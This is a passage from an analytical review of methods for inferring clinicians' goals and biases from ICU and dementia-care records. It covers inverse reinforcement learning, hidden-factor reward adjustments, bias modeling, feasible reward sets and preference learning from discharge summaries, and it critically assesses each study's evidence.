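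In *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues (2022) asked physicians to judge whether unusual decisions were mistakes. They used records of 24,658 intensive care stays to train models to predict which drugs and laboratory tests a patient would receive, and generated an alert when a doctor had not ordered one that the models had predicted with high probability. Sixteen physicians reviewed 400 of these alerts and judged 52% of them correct. The share was 66% for missing laboratory tests and 44% for missing drugs.

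Hauskrecht and colleagues consider this promising for an alarm system, and it may be, since a doctor can ignore a false alarm. It is less promising for pruning, because reviewers rejected nearly half of the alerts even though the alerts came only from models that predicted orders well. If unusual treatment for low blood pressure is similar, an analyst who discards it will throw out about as many sound decisions as poor ones. The reviewers may also share their colleagues' biases, in which case 52% is not an accurate error rate.

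### Grading decisions by what happened next

An analyst can also judge a decision by its apparent results instead of by how common it is. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, worked with clinicians to write rules that flag poor decisions from the patient's next set of measurements. One of their rules for sepsis gives a point for each of three signs that the patient is worse at the next four-hour step:

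- The organ failure score has risen.
- Lactate has risen and is above 2.
- Mean blood pressure has fallen and is below 65 mmHg.

The rule flags a decision if it has more points than the average for patients who started in a similar condition. For example, if similar patients average 0.8 points, the rule flags a decision with one point. This is fairer than flagging every decision after which a patient got worse, since some patients get worse under any treatment. For diabetes, the rule flags a decision if two measures of blood sugar have both risen by the next visit.

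The program then builds three policies: a poor one trained to copy the flagged decisions, a good one trained to imitate the other decisions while avoiding the flagged ones, and an intermediate one that chooses between the two at random. It applies all three to a separate set of patient records and fits a reward that gives the highest total to the good policy's choices and the lowest to the poor policy's. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to find the treatments that maximize this reward.

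Perera and colleagues ran the program on data from 12,305 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and 1,601 diabetes patients from a hospital in Singapore, keeping a quarter of each group for testing.

| Estimated outcome | Doctors | Best rival program | Smart Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients who die | 21.4% | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Diabetes patients whose blood sugar is high at the end | 73.6% | 66.4% | 58.2% |

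These large improvements are estimates from past care. No patient received the program's treatments, and Perera and colleagues leave clinical trials to future work. One of their measures relies on stretches of care in which doctors happened to do what the program would have done, so the 37,915 decisions in the sepsis test data provided only as much information as 860 would. To estimate death rates, the researchers grouped past patients by the reward the program expected for them and counted the deaths in each group. Patients with a high expected reward may have survived because they were less ill, so a program with high expected rewards may save fewer lives than the 11.9% suggests.

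They also found that deaths were usually lowest when the doctor's dose was close to the program's. Again, this need not mean that the program's dose was better, because doctors may give unusually high doses to patients who are sicker than the records show.

This approach has a better chance than pruning of catching a shared mistake. If most doctors give a harmful treatment and a few do not, the majority's patients should get worse more often, and the rule can flag the usual choice. But this works only if a few doctors decide differently and the harm shows up in the chosen measurements within hours. A blood pressure target that slightly raises the death rate a month later could go unnoticed.

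Unrecorded information is still a problem. If a doctor gives a higher dose to a patient who looks gray and the patient gets worse anyway, the rule attributes the decline to the dose. Perera and colleagues believe their design reduces such errors even when the records are incomplete, but they match patients only on recorded information.

The learned reward is also only partial evidence of what doctors want, because the analysts' rules determine which decisions it has to favor. Perera and colleagues note that it gives higher rewards to patients who survived, although they did not train it on deaths. This is less surprising given that the sepsis rules include the organ failure score, which indicates the risk of death.

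### Assuming that the doctors were right

Benac and colleagues illustrate the opposite approach with a simple example. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, treatment B is best for those with high, and 25% of patients have low blood pressure. Doctors always choose correctly, but the data set doesn't include blood pressure. An analyst using ordinary IRL will conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. The data fit equally well with the truth, which is that every decision was right and depended on the unrecorded blood pressure.

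According to Benac and colleagues, the choice between these explanations depends on whether the analyst trusts the records or the doctors more, and they place more trust in the doctors.

Pruning would be harmful in this example. The histories with treatment A fit the first reward worst, so an analyst who kept the best-fitting half of the data would drop all of them. The second reward would then favor B for everyone, including patients with low blood pressure.

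Instead of dropping these patients, Benac and colleagues look for the smallest hidden factor that would make their doctors' choices look near-optimal. They begin by fitting an ordinary reward, r̄, to the recorded measurements. They then freeze it and give each patient's stay its own adjustments:

r(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) · zₖ,ₐ

x is the patient's recorded measurements and a is the treatment. Each μₖ is a reference point, a particular combination of measurements, and κ equals 1 at that point and decreases with distance from it. zₖ,ₐ is a bonus or penalty for treatment a when the patient is near point k. For example, a positive z for vasopressors near a point with low urine output would make those drugs more attractive whenever this patient's urine output was low.

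The algorithm searches for values of z that bring the model's choices close to the doctor's while keeping the total size of z small. It counts each stay's adjustments once, no matter how many decisions they explain, because one missing fact can affect a whole course of treatment.

The size of the adjustments z matters because large enough adjustments could reproduce any sequence of treatments. The formula adds z to the reward directly. If the algorithm could first multiply z by a large number, a tiny z would have a huge effect and its size would mean nothing. Freezing r̄ ensures that the adjustments account only for what the recorded measurements could not.

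### When the missing fact is known

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated problems where they could hide facts. In the navigation tasks, a traveler on a map turns left or right depending on something the analyst can't see. In the cancer simulator, a program decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. They used 500 simulated histories for each task, then turned to real patients with low blood pressure. The navigation figures in the table cover only the places where the traveler has to choose a direction.

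| Task | Match with ordinary IRL | Match with adjustments | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one turn, one hidden fact | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation: two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation: two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer: one weak predictor hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: two measurements hidden | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
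| Cancer: only the month visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: only time visible | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the size of z increased with the amount of hidden information. It was about the same whether one hidden fact controlled one turn or two, but more than doubled when there were two separate facts. The adjustments also sorted the journeys into the right number of groups, two for one hidden fact and four for two.

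In the cancer simulator, z grew as Benac and colleagues hid more measurements. The adjustments were largest when ordinary IRL predicted treatment badly. With only the month visible, for example, this happened around months 3, 9 and 22. In a hospital, large adjustments could show researchers where in a patient's treatment to look for the missing information.

These results show that the method can detect a missing fact when the decision-maker uses it well. None of the simulations included a decision-maker who made systematic mistakes, so they don't show whether the method would mistake a bias for missing information.

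### Why 89.4% does not vindicate the doctors

The intensive care data covered 1,684 stays and about 100,000 hourly steps. At each step the doctor could give a vasopressor, fluid, both or neither. Using the 14 recorded measurements and the time, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) matched 63.2% of doctors' actions. The adjustments raised this to 89.4%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that seemingly inconsistent doctors were responding to something unrecorded, because the algorithm fitted each stay's adjustments to the treatments given during that same stay. With 30 reference points and four possible actions, it had 120 numbers to adjust for each stay, while the average stay contained about 59 decisions. The penalty on size pushes many of those numbers toward zero, but the method still has a lot of freedom to fit whatever the doctor did.

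The final match means little, because the version given only the time reached 90.2%, slightly more than the version that also had blood pressure, lactate and every other measurement. Blood pressure surely helps predict how doctors treat low blood pressure. Benac and colleagues compare their result of around 90% with 50% to 60% for the strongest earlier methods on the same task. Their 63.2%, before any adjustment to the individual patient, is probably the fairer figure to compare.

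We would also expect a match this high if doctors just had different habits. If one doctor always starts vasopressors early and another always tries fluids first, whatever the patient's condition, the algorithm can give the first doctor's patients a bonus for vasopressors and the second doctor's patients a bonus for fluids. Both doctors will then look near-optimal. The adjustments give each stay a slightly different reward, and that difference could equally represent a fact about the patient or the doctor's preferences or routine.

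The size of z is more informative. It falls from 13.66 to 5.63 when the algorithm has all the measurements, so the measurements explain much of why patients received different treatments. Adding only weak predictors hardly changes z, as expected. The remaining 5.63 is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how well the doctors chose. If they were near-optimal, it indicates the least information that could be missing; otherwise, it combines missing information with error in unknown proportions. It also has no natural scale for judging whether it is large or small, and Benac and colleagues report no error bars.

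They suggest using the size of z to decide whether to collect better data or to treat later analyses of the data with caution, but they do not claim to recover the missing facts. This is good advice whether doctors' unexpected decisions stem from missing information or error, because records that don't account for those decisions are a poor basis for training a treatment program.

Neither this method nor pruning would detect a bias that all doctors share, because ordinary IRL builds it into r̄ at the start and leaves the algorithm nothing to explain.

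### Evidence that could decide

Outcomes can show whether doctors know something that isn't in the records. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide which of them to admit to the hospital. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and pulse, and the study tested whether doctors also made good use of other information.

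They paired patients who had the same nine facts and imagined swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. A decision counted as correct if the doctor admitted someone who went on to have a bad outcome, such as needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, or sent home someone who did not. If doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, swapping would be as likely to help as to hurt. Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse and only 2 would have made them better. (The other swaps made no difference, for example because the doctor had admitted both patients.)

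So the doctors did have useful information that the score lacked, but they were not better than the score overall. They admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who had a bad outcome. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have meant admitting 80% of patients, including 98% of those who had a bad outcome. Doctors can therefore use unrecorded information well and still make worse decisions than a simple rule, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) reports similar but only suggestive evidence from 2,893 patients in what appears to be the same data set, so it adds little independent support.

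This test is harder to apply to intensive care. Alur and colleagues caution that it ignores the possibility that the decision itself changes the outcome. In their study, a separate specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, which reduces the problem. A vasopressor, however, is meant to change the outcome. If patients who received it did worse than others with the same records, the drug may have harmed them, or the doctor may have correctly seen that they were in danger.

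Shift rotas could help distinguish mistakes from missing information if they assign patients to doctors almost at random. In the example with treatments A and B, 25% of patients have low blood pressure and need A. If doctors are responding to blood pressure, each should give A to about a quarter of patients. If one doctor gives it to half and another to none, the difference must come from the doctors. This comparison would not detect a mistake that all the doctors made equally often. Detecting that would require a trial that assigned the treatments at random.

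Researchers can also record the suspected missing fact and see whether it explains the decisions. If adding blood pressure to the data nearly eliminates the hidden factor, the doctors were probably responding to blood pressure or something closely related to it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did something similar when they added ECG results to their heart attack algorithm. But explaining a decision does not show that it was right, since doctors can consistently give a measurement too much weight.

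The simplest way to tell a mistake from missing information may be to ask the doctor while the patient is still in the hospital. TrialX, a website that lists clinical trials, describes a study in the intensive care units of two hospitals in Pittsburgh. An AI model flags unusual care as it happens, and a clinician checks the alert against the patient's records. If the alert seems relevant, that clinician contacts the treating clinician, who is free to do nothing. A doctor who immediately changes the order probably overlooked something. One who keeps it and mentions a fact missing from the records, such as a reaction to the drug years ago, probably had a good reason. Some answers will be harder to classify, because a doctor acting out of habit may also offer a plausible clinical reason.

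## Diagnosing dementia: estimating a doctor's biases together with the goal

When nobody can ask the doctor, an analyst can build possible biases into the model and estimate their size from the records. Jarrett and colleagues proposed a general framework for this, inverse decision modeling, and tried it on decisions about brain scans for patients who might have dementia.

### Beliefs first, then actions

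A doctor assessing memory loss can't observe the disease directly and has to form a belief about it from test results. Jarrett and colleagues therefore split the decision-maker into two parts. A *recognition policy* turns each new observation into an updated belief, such as a 70% chance of dementia. A *decision policy* turns that belief into an action, such as ordering a scan. Either part can go wrong. A doctor may misread a scan but act sensibly on the mistaken belief, or read it correctly but order another one for no good reason.

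Ordinary IRL fixes the doctor's rationality and estimates the reward. Jarrett and colleagues mostly do the reverse. They fix the reward at what the doctor ought to want and estimate three parameters that describe how the doctor's behavior departs from it.

The first, α, measures how flexibly the doctor chooses:

P(a | b) ∝ P₀(a) · exp(Q(b, a) / α)

Here b is the doctor's current belief, Q(b, a) is the long-run value of action a given that belief, and P₀ is a default, such as a clinical guideline. This is the noisy-choice formula with a default added, except that α now divides the value. A doctor with a large α therefore sticks to the default whatever the patient needs.

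The second, β, measures optimism. The doctor is unsure how the disease progresses and how accurate the tests are, and considers several possible accounts. An optimistic doctor gives extra weight to accounts under which things would go well:

weight on an account ∝ neutral weight · exp(value if the account is true / β)

A small positive β means strong optimism, and a very large one means almost none.

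The third parameter, η, penalizes changing one's mind. Jarrett and colleagues describe a doctor with a high η as less adaptive, and link it to confirmation bias and to neglecting how common a disease is. In their simulation, such a doctor still interprets each test result correctly but settles on a diagnosis with less evidence.

### Two reasons for stopping early

In the simulation, half of the patients are sick, and each test gives the right answer 70% of the time. The doctor loses 1 point for each test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis, and loses 36 for a wrong one. After one, two and three positive results, the chance of disease is 70%, 84% and 93%. An unbiased doctor waits for the third positive result before diagnosing dementia.

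Two biased doctors stop testing after the second positive result. One is optimistic and overrates the test. If the test were 80% accurate, two positive results would mean a 94% chance of disease. The other correctly puts the chance at 84% but has a high η and stops anyway. Jarrett and colleagues analyzed simulated decisions by both doctors, first with the goal fixed and then with ordinary Bayesian IRL, which instead assumes the doctor is perfectly rational.

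| What the analyst fixes | Conclusion about the optimistic doctor | Conclusion about the less adaptive doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The goal: a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times as bad as a correct one is good | Overrates the evidence | Needs too little evidence |
| Perfect rationality | Thinks a wrong diagnosis is 2.7 times as bad | Thinks a wrong diagnosis is 2.6 times as bad |

An analyst who assumes the doctor is rational will mistake either bias for mild unconcern about wrong diagnoses. The resulting estimates, 2.7 and 2.6, are too close to tell the two biases apart, since the difference is well within the margin of error. Conversely, if an unbiased doctor really considers a wrong diagnosis only 2.7 times as bad, an analyst who assumes the figure is 3.6 will find a bias that isn't there.

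The framework could distinguish the two doctors because the analyst knew the goal, the true accuracy of the tests, the discount factor and the possible forms of bias, none of which hospital records contain.

### Brain scans for real patients

The patient data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research study with visits every six months. Jarrett and colleagues removed incomplete records, which left 1,626 of the 1,737 patients. Each patient had normal function, mild impairment or dementia. At each visit, the clinician had the result of a cognitive test and could order an MRI scan. Jarrett and colleagues deducted 1 point for each scan and awarded 2.5 points once the clinician's belief in any diagnosis passed 90%. They estimated a neutral account of the disease and the tests from the data.

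The estimate of β was 3.86 for all patients, but 602 for patients with the genetic risk factor ApoE4, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. Suppose one account of the disease would give the clinician 2.5 points more than another. A β of 3.86 multiplies the relative weight of the more favorable account by 1.9, while 602 multiplies it by only 1.004. Clinicians therefore look optimistic overall but nearly neutral for these three groups, and the differences among the three large estimates have almost no effect on the weights. Jarrett and colleagues note that the pattern fits medical knowledge about these risk factors.

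The pattern could also come from the fixed values. Suppose a scan has a 30% chance of taking the clinician past 90% certainty. Ignoring later visits, it is worth 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 points, which is less than its cost. A clinician who orders it seems to believe the chance is at least 40%, and so looks optimistic. If the analyst had set the cost at 0.5, the same order would have been sensible. Likewise, if clinicians value early diagnosis more for some patients than for others, a model with one fixed reward will represent that as a difference in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues report dementia results for only one set of fixed values, so it is unclear how much the estimates depend on those values.

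Research studies also tend to scan participants on a schedule. To the extent that this study did, the estimates reflect its protocol rather than the clinicians' judgment. The median patient had only three consecutive visits, which is little evidence about how beliefs change over time.

Jarrett and colleagues checked that their model predicted decisions about as well as other models. On one standard measure it scored 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.81 for programs that only imitate clinicians and 0.78 to 0.79 for IRL with no biases. The differences were not statistically significant. The added structure therefore did little harm to the predictions, but the records also provide little evidence for telling biased clinicians with the stated goal apart from rational clinicians with a different one.

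They would probably accept this, because they present the parameters as an "as-if" description and not as a claim about what happens in a clinician's head. A hospital could use such a description in an audit to compare how far its departments depart from the goal their doctors should aim for, but it would have to supply that goal itself.

### Accuracy, speed and the cost of tests

A year earlier, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, had estimated goals in a similar diagnostic problem. At each step, the doctor can order a test or settle on a diagnosis. Waiting is risky because the patient may develop a complication first, and the risk depends on both the disease and the test. The doctor tries to minimize

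loss = A · (wrong diagnosis) + B · (complication before diagnosis) + C · (cost of tests)

A, B and C are the weights on accuracy, speed and cost. A and B can differ by disease, and C by test.

Suppose a test would cut the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 10%, with a 2% risk of a complication in the meantime. Let A be 10, B be 20 and the weighted cost of the test be 0.5. Deciding now has an expected loss of 2.0, while testing first has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.98 = 1.88, so the doctor orders the test. If B were 30, or if B stayed at 20 and the weighted cost rose to 0.7, the expected loss from testing would be 2.08 and the doctor would decide at once. A doctor who skips this test may therefore be worried about delay or about cost. To tell which, the analyst needs to see the doctor's decisions about other tests with different risks and costs.

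The method estimates the weights using a model of noisy choice and a random walk, much as the ventilator study did. Jarrett and van der Schaar tested it only on simulated doctors. In one example, a doctor checking patients before surgery considered one kind of error three times as serious as the other, and the method recovered this preference.

Another example concerned *prescription bias*, an unjustified preference for one test over another. Jarrett and van der Schaar define it as a difference in the weights C that remains after accounting for what each test costs. They simulated 300 cases at a hospital that secretly favored one of two tests for the same disease and 1,000 cases at other hospitals that did not. The method found unequal weights at the first hospital and nearly equal weights at the others.

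An auditor might use this to look for doctors who earn money from a particular test. But the method assumes that the analyst knows how accurate and risky each test is. If the favored test gives faster results at that hospital, or its staff are better at performing it, the weights will differ for a good reason. The auditor would need local data on accuracy, delays and complications before treating the difference as a bias.

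Jarrett and van der Schaar also tried the method with the wrong model of the doctor's strategy. Their simulated doctor looked only one step ahead and had different thresholds for diagnosing two diseases. When the analyst assumed optimal planning, the method attributed the different thresholds to the doctor caring more about getting one disease right than the other. Jarrett and van der Schaar consider this acceptable because the result describes what the doctor effectively prioritizes and puts different doctors on a common scale. They add that the assumed strategy still has to be reasonably close to the real one, since the method would give meaningless results for a doctor who chose at random.

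This defense is reasonable if the goal is to compare doctors, but not if the goal is to build a program that improves on them, because the program would adopt the effects of their short-sightedness as goals. The analyst can also give the method a list of candidate strategies and have it select the one that fits best, but this helps only if the list includes the doctor's real strategy.

### Learning the bias from data

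A program that could learn the bias without a list would be better. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents that walked around small maps with walls, rewards and penalties. One agent was optimal. Of the five biased agents, two put too much weight on immediate rewards, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its steps would lead, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors.

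A neural network learned how an agent turns a map and a set of rewards into actions. The program then ran the network in reverse, searching for the rewards that would lead it to the observed actions. As Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies, this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps, and added one of two other assumptions:

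- *Some goals are known.* The network learned the bias from 7,000 maps with known rewards, and the program then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others.
- *The agent is close to optimal.* The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted to the real one while the program inferred the rewards on all 8,000 maps.

They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the best possible true reward this earned.

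| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Optimal agent's actions predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned bias, some goals known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned bias, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned bias, starting from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
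| Exact calculation that assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, which reduced the reward substantially. For the optimal agent, an exact calculation achieved 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned versions achieved less than 90%. Shah and colleagues conclude that analysts will need a middle ground between learning everything and assuming known biases. Better networks may have narrowed this gap since 2019, but they would not remove the need for the assumptions.

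The network that started from scratch predicted the optimal agent's actions best but recovered almost nothing of its goals. The exact calculation was the best at recovering goals, even though it was the worst at predicting actions, partly because several actions are often equally good. Choosing the method that best predicted actions would therefore have meant choosing the least accurate reward, which is the clearest warning for medicine in these results.

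The systematic biases also did much less damage in these maps than random errors did. The exact calculation earned 96% to 99% for four of the five biased agents without random errors and 87.5% for the short-sighted one, but only 8.7% for an unbiased agent that made random errors. A biased agent often takes a strange route but still reaches the right place, which shows where it wanted to go. A doctor who judges the odds of disease to be twice what they are tests different patients, so clinical biases may harm the inference more.

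To use the first method in a hospital, researchers would need many decisions for which they already knew the doctor's goal. Training simulators might provide some, if the instructors set the scoring and the doctors accepted it. Researchers would then have to assume that doctors have the same biases on the ward. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases for different tasks. For example, doctors who give too much weight to chest pain might not make a similar mistake with memory loss.

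### How wrong the assumed bias can be

Any assumed or learned bias will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate took up this question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and later measured the size of the resulting errors. Let f be the analyst's model of how goals lead to behavior, and let g be how doctors actually behave. If the doctors' true reward is R₂, the analyst sees the behavior g(R₂) and infers some reward R₁ that would explain it:

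f(R₁) = g(R₂)

Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust* to g if R₁ and R₂ can never be more than ε apart. (They add some technical conditions, such as that the analyst's model can produce any behavior the doctors might show.)

Before comparing the two rewards, Skalse and Abate remove differences that can't affect which policy is better and rescale both rewards to the same size. The resulting measure is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites.

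The doctor who tests at a 2% risk illustrates this scale. Suppose the only decision is whether to test, and patients fall into two groups, with risks of 1% and 3%. An analyst who assumes the doctor's beliefs are accurate infers a weight of 49 on a missed case. If the doctor actually exaggerates the odds by 10%, the error in this simple problem is small, with the inferred reward about 0.10 from the true one. If the doctor doubles the odds, the distance is 0.52, and the inferred reward favors testing the 3% group when the true one does not.

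In other problems, a small change in behavior can reverse the inferred reward. Under a noisy-choice model, doctors who give a drug to 51% of patients in some state slightly prefer giving it, while doctors who give it to 49% slightly prefer withholding it. The behavior differs by two percentage points, but after rescaling, the two rewards are exact opposites, at a distance of 1. An analyst could avoid this error by treating such doctors as indifferent. Mistakes about the discount factor and the effects of treatment, which Skalse and Abate single out, are harder to notice.

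Their results cover problems with a finite number of states and assume that the analyst sees the doctor's full policy, so the errors they describe would remain even with unlimited records. To limit these errors, a hospital would need separate evidence of how far ahead its doctors look and what effects they expect from each treatment.

*Human irrationality* gives an example of how a bias, if modeled correctly, can help an observer infer preferences. Two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent walks away whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An overoptimistic agent heads for the larger one. Similarly, a surgeon who underestimates the danger of two operations may reveal which outcome they value more by choosing one, while a more careful colleague would refuse both.

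### A set of possible goals

Instead of modeling the bias, an analyst can specify only how much harm it does. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the analyst has a limit εₖ for each doctor k, which is the most by which that doctor falls short of the best possible policy. Their method then keeps every reward r that is consistent with all the limits:

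(best achievable total under r) − (doctor k's total under r) ≤ εₖ, for every k

The result is a *feasible reward set*, a whole range of goals that the doctors might have.

Suppose half of the patients have a 1% risk of disease and half have a 3% risk, and a doctor tests only those at 3%. If the analyst assumes the doctor decides perfectly, a missed case must count between 32 and 99 times as much as a needless test. That range excludes the true weight of 24.5 for a doctor who overestimates the odds of disease by a factor of two. If the analyst instead allows the doctor's decisions to fall short of the best possible by the equivalent of 0.12 needless tests per patient, the range widens to between 24 and 123 and includes the true weight. With the same allowance, a colleague who tests nobody can have a weight of at most 40, so the two doctors together narrow the range to between 24 and 40.

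Kim and colleagues prove that the set can only shrink as data on more doctors are added. They also show that, under either of two conditions, it comes close to the set of rewards that an optimal doctor's decisions would have allowed. The first condition is that some doctor, or some mixture of doctors, behaves almost optimally. The second doesn't require a near-optimal doctor, but the data must cover enough different kinds of behavior. For every seriously wrong reward, some doctor's decisions must rule it out, and that doctor's declared limit must be close to the real shortfall.

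A test of the second condition used maps with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated agent knew only one. Under the inferred reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one agent and by 0.043 with 20. The shortfall for a maximum entropy method, which tends to reward whatever people do often, fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The new method also did better with a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly.

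A hospital might meet the coverage condition if its doctors have different strengths. One may be good with fluids and another with ventilators, and their decisions together could reveal their shared goal. But the method assumes that they all have the same goal. If their goals differ, as the Danish clinics' goals seemed to on antibiotic resistance, the set may contain the wrong rewards or be empty.

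The limits are even harder to supply. They must be loose enough to include the true goal, but the analyst can't calculate how far a doctor falls short of that goal without knowing it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. In medicine, that check would need a measure such as deaths or missed diagnoses, which doesn't come from the doctors' own choices, and someone would have to decide how much each outcome counts.

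Even with good limits, the set always contains a useless reward that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that most favors the demonstrators over a policy known to be much worse. A hospital could instead keep the whole set and check whether a proposed treatment is better under every reward in it. If the answer depends on the reward, as it would for testing a patient at 3% when the weight could be anywhere from 24 to 40, the records aren't enough to decide.

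## Notes, overrides and ratings: evidence of goals beyond the treatments given

Doctors leave evidence of their goals outside treatment records when they write accounts of how patients fared, reject advice from software, or grade answers to medical questions. Each kind of evidence could narrow the range of goals consistent with the treatment records, but each has its own biases.

### Scoring a hospital stay from its discharge summary

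When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary describing why the patient came, what happened and how they were when they left. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used these summaries to learn a reward for treating sepsis. The researchers reasoned that the summaries contain judgments that a record of survival leaves out. One survivor may go home well, for example, while another needs dialysis for life.

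They took 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and had a language model read each summary and score the stay:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden decline that doctors might have been able to change |
| 2 | Death after a long or unavoidable decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, or a move to hospice care |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

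The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis.

The method then pairs stays that have different scores and fits a reward under which the better stay tends to have the higher total. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisy-choice formula applied to two whole stays:

P(stay i is better than stay j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Rᵢ is the sum of the rewards for every four-hour step of stay i. If one stay's total is a point higher than the other's, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being the better stay. A pair gets more weight when its scores are further apart and its summaries are more informative. For example, a pair with scores of 5 and 3 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44, while a pair with scores of 4 and 3 and ratings of 0.5 each has a weight of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

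Tan and colleagues compared the result with three hand-designed rewards. The table shows the rank correlation between each stay's total reward and the patient's outcome, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Reward | Days without organ support | Death | Vasopressor use | Better discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
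| Organ failure and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Early warning score | 0.22 | −0.48 | −0.17 | 0.41 |

Shuffling the scores among patients nearly eliminated the correlations, so the summaries supply useful information. The lead on discharge destination is less impressive, because the language model was told in its instructions that going home generally reflects a good recovery.

They also trained a treatment policy on each reward and measured how far doctors' doses were from the policy's. For each standard deviation of distance from the summary-based policy, patients had 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, compared with 0.62 fewer for the survival-only policy. Distance from each of the two policies was about equally associated with death. Distance from the summary-based policy also had the strongest link with organ support among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

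Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but they say these associations don't establish cause. Their finding that doctors who depart from the policy treat more heavily is especially weak. The policy favors minimal treatment for less ill patients, so a doctor who departs from it for those patients can do little except treat more.

The reward itself may have a similar problem. The comparisons rank whole stays and don't show which treatment helped, so the reward may penalize vasopressors just because sicker patients receive them.

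### Whose preferences are these?

The language model scored the doctors' summaries on a scale that the researchers wrote. The scale puts a sudden death below an expected one and gives hospice care a 3 even if the patient wanted it. Three clinicians applied the same scale to 150 summaries. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. The model therefore seems to apply the scale much as clinicians do, but this doesn't show that clinicians would have chosen that scale, and no doctor ranked these patients by preference.

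The method avoids assuming that doctors' decisions are near-optimal. If a doctor's mistake leads to a bad outcome, the stay gets a low score, and the method does not learn the mistake as a goal. But it mostly learns the researchers' idea of a good outcome, using doctors' descriptions as evidence.

### Notes written for insurers and lawyers

Doctors write notes for billing as well as to describe patients. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, one surgeon says, "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* explains that US payment rules have rewarded longer notes since 1995, and cites a study of over 26,000 notes in which physicians had typed only 18% of the text and copied or imported the rest.

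Fear of complaints has a similar effect. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a review of interviews and similar studies, found that clinicians mentioned extra documentation more often than any other defensive change. A British family doctor in *What do primary care staff think about patients accessing electronic health records?* describes recording that a consultation was difficult, in case the patient later complained.

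Some notes are also inaccurate, and omissions are common. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, had observers follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient encounters. Observation confirmed only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the trainees recorded asking about, and 53.2% of the body systems they recorded examining. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits to veterans' clinics with the notes and found that most notes left something out.

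An invented examination probably matters little to the sepsis reward, because the language model read mainly the narrative parts of each summary. Fear of lawsuits is a bigger worry, because it gives doctors a reason to describe a death as inevitable, and whether a death seems avoidable partly determines whether it scores 1 or 2. Billing could distort the scores of survivors. Clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reported adding details about the severity of illness to support billing, which could make one patient's recovery look worse than another's.

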